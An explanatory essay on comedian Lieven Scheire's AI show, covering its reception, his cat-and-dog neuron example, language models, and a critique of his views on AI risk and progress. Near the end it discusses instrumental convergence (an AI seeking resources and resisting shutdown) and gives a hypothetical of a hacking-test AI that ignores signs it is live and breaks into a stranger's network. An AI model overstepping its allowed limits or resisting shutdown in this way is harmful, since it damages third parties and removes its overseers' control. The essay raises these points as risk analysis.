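Scheire was performing his artificial intelligence show by 2023, when he gave it as a keynote at the Love Tomorrow Campus, an initiative of the dance festival Tomorrowland, according to Beyond the Joke's *UK Dates For Comedian, Physics Nerd and Science Commentator Lieven Scheire*. The theatre Capitole Gent lists eighteen evenings in Ghent, Antwerp and Hasselt between November 2023 and November 2024. According to the blurb for his book on the subject, in Standaard Boekhandel's *AI*, the show sold more than 160,000 tickets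 in its first year. Lieven Scheire's *Lieven GOES UK* puts his regular audiences at 1,500 or more. At 1,500 a night, 160,000 tickets would take about 107 evenings, or two a week for a year, which is demanding but possible.

After a few years of touring Belgium and the Netherlands, Scheire ended the show's run on a 26 December in the Lotto Arena, the largest venue he had played. The book is a beginner's introduction to neural networks, with advice on trying out AI and deciding whether to use it. It came out in Dutch and English. Hebban's *AI* lists the English paperback, published in July 2024, at 224 pages.

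In March 2026 he took the show on what he called his first British tour, with sixteen dates scheduled from Leeds on the 11th to Doncaster on the 31st. Several were in studio theatres, much smaller venues than the Lotto Arena. He told Beyond the Joke's *Rarely Asked Questions* that he must still be a dreamer to attempt it, and described himself as a "translator" of the opaque language of science and technology.

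Reviewers liked the show, though there are fewer serious reviews of it than of his 2015 run in Edinburgh. *Lieven Scheire's Artificial Intelligence (A.I.)* quotes a four-star review from the Flemish magazine *Focus Knack*. Gilroy, a physics student who wrote *Lieven Scheire review* for a Bristol student newspaper, took along a humanities student who would never have chosen a science show. The guest enjoyed the Brexit jokes and left with a much better grasp of AI. Scheire told people they could go into "standby mode" when the explanation became technical. Sarah Edwards of SLAP Mag, who saw the show in Worcester, found it "surprisingly reassuring".

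None of them complained, as the Edinburgh critics had, that the jokes were separate from the science. The subject probably helps, because an AI demonstration can be funny and informative at once. In Mechelen in March 2024, Scheire used a picture of a platypus on a horse at the local market to show how much the software had improved, according to ie-net's *Theatershow Lieven Scheire op zaterdag 2 Maart 2024 in het Theatrium Mechelen* (2024). He also had AI write a platypus's break-up letter.

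### Cats, dogs and collars

On 1 June 2026 Scheire gave a half-hour version of the show to software developers in London and said he felt "pretty peer reviewed". The transcript in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026) is the fullest public account of how he explains AI. He sums up AI as "a new kind of software that is good at pattern recognition".

Older software follows rules that people wrote. Scheire's example is a program that asks five people their age, adds up the answers and divides by five. Nobody has managed to write such rules for telling cats from dogs. Both animals come in many colours, so colour doesn't distinguish them, and a rule based on two dark eyes fails when the animal is in profile. Programmers therefore give a neural network labelled pictures instead of rules and let it adjust itself.

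A single artificial neuron is enough to show the principle. Suppose its three inputs record whether the animal in a picture has pointed ears, a long snout and a collar, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it counts and in which direction. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. A sum above zero means "cat" and anything else means "dog". The weights start out arbitrary, say 0.2 for the ears, 0.4 for the snout and −0.5 for the collar.

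The first picture shows a cat with pointed ears and a collar:

(1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.5) = −0.3

The neuron outputs "dog", which is wrong. Because the sum was too low, the training program raises the weight of every input that was present, here by 0.2. The ears now have a weight of 0.4 and the collar −0.3, while the snout stays at 0.4 because it was absent. The same picture now gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the output is "cat".

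The next picture shows a dog with a long snout, floppy ears and no collar. The sum is 0.4, so the neuron outputs "cat", which is wrong again, this time because the sum is too high. The program lowers the snout's weight to 0.2, but the neuron still gets the picture wrong, so the program lowers the weight to 0. The neuron now classifies this picture as "dog" and still classifies the first one as "cat".

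Real networks start from pixels, not from a list of features such as ears and snouts, and have many layers with millions or billions of weights. A method called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Scheire leaves that out and refers people who want the mathematics to the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown.

He compares training to the way a smell can bring back a childhood memory, because brain cells that are often active together build stronger connections, and in training the picture of a cat and the word "cat" are active together. The comparison is easy to remember, but it leaves out the role of mistakes, since the neuron described above changed its weights only when its answer was wrong.

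The example also shows how training can go wrong. The collar still has a weight of −0.3, so it counts as evidence for a dog. If nearly all the dogs in the training pictures wear collars and the cats don't, the neuron will make few mistakes that could lead training to correct this weight. It will do well until it is given a picture of a cat with a collar and less obvious ears.

Scheire's example of this problem is a network that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. Researchers found this by altering one small area of a picture at a time and measuring how much the answer changed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who published the case in 2016, had chosen the pictures so that the network would make this mistake, because they wanted to know whether people would notice. Scheire tells it as an accident. His other cases include a skin cancer app that looked for the doctor's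 ruler beside the spot, and a camera at a Scottish football ground that kept following the assistant referee's bald head instead of the ball.

In each case, the developers had not written the faulty rule and could not find it by reading the program. Scheire calls this the "black box" and considers it the main difference from older software, where a human thinks of the solution first. He compares such a network to Belgian politics, saying that both work, nobody quite knows why, and people had therefore better not touch them.

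### From pictures to sentences

A language model learns from text through the same kind of training. Given the words "the cat sat on the", it calculates a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 40 per cent for "mat", 15 per cent for "sofa" and almost nothing for "moon". In practice it often works with pieces of words. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the word that actually came next serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. If the original sentence ended in "sofa", the training program adjusts the weights to make "sofa" a little more likely.

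Gilroy compared this to the three suggestions above a phone keyboard, except that the model goes on to complete its own sentence. The Belgian music site Concertnews had already published a good example. *A.I. about A.I. by Lieven Scheire* (2023) consists of three fluent reviews of the show by ChatGPT, one favourable, one mixed and one hostile, none of them based on seeing a performance. The favourable one praises "robotic performers", which nobody who saw the show mentions. The hostile one complains about the pacing but adds that it is "entirely hypothetical".

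Scheire concludes that language models imitate language. He told the developers in London that a model asked for a story about a cat has no concept of a cat, and that the word is only a data point that statistically follows the one before. But he added that a model's sonnet about an animal and an emotion "absolutely blows my mind", and that there was a lot of room for debate.

He was right to leave that possibility open. Developers train a network to predict the next word, but that task doesn't determine how a network that does it well works inside. For example, the surest way to predict what comes after "17 × 24 =" is to do the multiplication.

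After this first stage, developers train chatbots by rewarding answers that people prefer or that solve a problem. Scheire told What's On that the answers of language models "echo what the average internet user writes". His description fits the first stage better than the finished chatbot, and the later training matters for his views on risk.

### The loom and the Terminator

In interviews for the British tour, Scheire mostly played down AI. He called the term "mostly clever marketing" because it suggests consciousness. He said that language models have none and that it is uncertain whether this technology ever could. He added that nobody knows what causes consciousness in humans. He may well be right about the models, but without knowing the cause, he can't be as sure as he sounds that they lack consciousness.

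Scheire told What's On that AI is "the 'loom' of knowledge work". Looms made production more efficient and caused massive protests, he said, yet manual labour still exists. If AI brings similar gains, he thinks people could move towards a four-day week. The comparison is encouraging about work in general, but less so for people in the position of the hand weavers, whose trade largely disappeared. A shorter week also depends on who receives the gains, which is more a political question than a technical one.

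Scheire thinks people "completely misjudge" the risks because they are watching for a killer robot like the Terminator. Meanwhile, he said, companies are training AI to play the stock market and selling military drones with facial recognition. He expects the real danger to come from something nobody is watching for, such as a seemingly trivial glitch with massive consequences.

He doesn't expect it to come from a machine that wants power. "Your PC is not angry when you turn it off," he says, arguing that humans have a drive to dominate because they evolved with it, and that software did not evolve that way.

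This is a good answer to the fear of malice. Evolution favoured animals that competed successfully for food, mates and rank, and there is no reason to assume that a network trained on text or tasks would come to enjoy power for its own sake. But many researchers who worry about advanced AI don't assume that it would. They worry that a system that is good at completing tasks may try to obtain access, money and computing power because these are useful for almost any task. It may also resist being switched off, because then it could not finish its task. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It requires only a system that pursues a goal, without anger or instinct, and developers create such systems when they reward models for getting results.

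To see the difference, suppose a company is testing how well an AI system can break into computers. The testers tell the system that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The system finds signs that its surroundings are real, gives them little weight because its task is to get in, and breaks into a stranger's network without hiding anything.

Scheire would be right that there is no evil mastermind in this case, and that the trouble begins with the kind of dull technical mistake he warns about. But the system does harm even without a drive to dominate. If it also took over extra computers to finish sooner, that would be instrumental convergence in the strict sense.

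The PC is therefore a poor comparison, because it mostly runs older software whose rules someone wrote. Scheire himself teaches that AI is a new kind of software, in which nobody wrote the rules. This distinction is easy to miss. Narkunaite found it "soothing" to hear that AI is software and has no wish to dominate, and she reasoned that AI only results from programming that another person has written, which is nearly the opposite of what Scheire had told the developers.

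According to Gilroy, Scheire ended the Bristol show by saying that it is right to be worried, and that people should learn about AI "so you can worry about the right things". That is sound advice, and his examples of cats, snow and rulers are a good start. But Edwards left the Worcester show comforted and an interview reassured Narkunaite, so people seem to remember "It's only software" better than what he says about the black box.

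### After GPT-5

Ahead of the tour, Scheire told What's On that a new breakthrough changes the conversation about AI every few months, and that he adapts the show when needed. He also said that the newest language models, "like GPT-5", weren't much better than the previous ones, and wondered whether rapid progress was over or artificial general intelligence (AGI) was around the corner. He told Narkunaite that AI was "very far" from taking over purely human tasks.

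A single release is weak evidence either way. OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so each looked like a small step even though the total improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was large.

The error in next-word prediction falls fairly steadily as developers train larger networks on more text with more computing power. But each further gain takes a much larger increase in all three, so Scheire could not tell from the trend alone how long rapid progress would last.

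Scheire's view had changed little by June. In London he put a question mark after AGI on his list of next steps and said he doubted that this technology had the architecture for conceptual thinking. He also demonstrated Photomath, an app that solves a mathematical problem from a photograph, and explained that AI only reads the formula while ordinary software does the mathematics. That is true of Photomath, but language models can also do mathematics. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have copied the answers from the internet, and if this is "imitation", the term has to include working out new answers. Such results don't prove that a model thinks as a person does, and whether AGI will follow is still disputed.

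Jeroen Baert, a computer scientist and regular on the Nerdland podcast, approaches AI with less wonder than Scheire. His show *Bedankt voor uw data* ("Thank you for your data"), subtitled "on artificial (un)intelligence", was due to premiere in Mechelen on 23 October 2026. According to his site, he is a little tired of a world that has been under AI's spell for five years, and wants to strip down the hype and show how hilariously and expensively the technology can fail. The site calls a takeover by superintelligence "a BIG if". Scheire's publicity, by contrast, introduces AI as a "superhero" that may become the listener's friend, butler or guardian angel. The same promoter, Captain Comedy, has put on both shows.

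When What's On asked Scheire whether everyone would soon have a robot at home, he talked mostly about language models and AGI. He takes up the question in his next show, *Robots*, which is about humanoid robots and what they mean for life and work. He is due to perform it at Capitole Gent from 21 January 2027.
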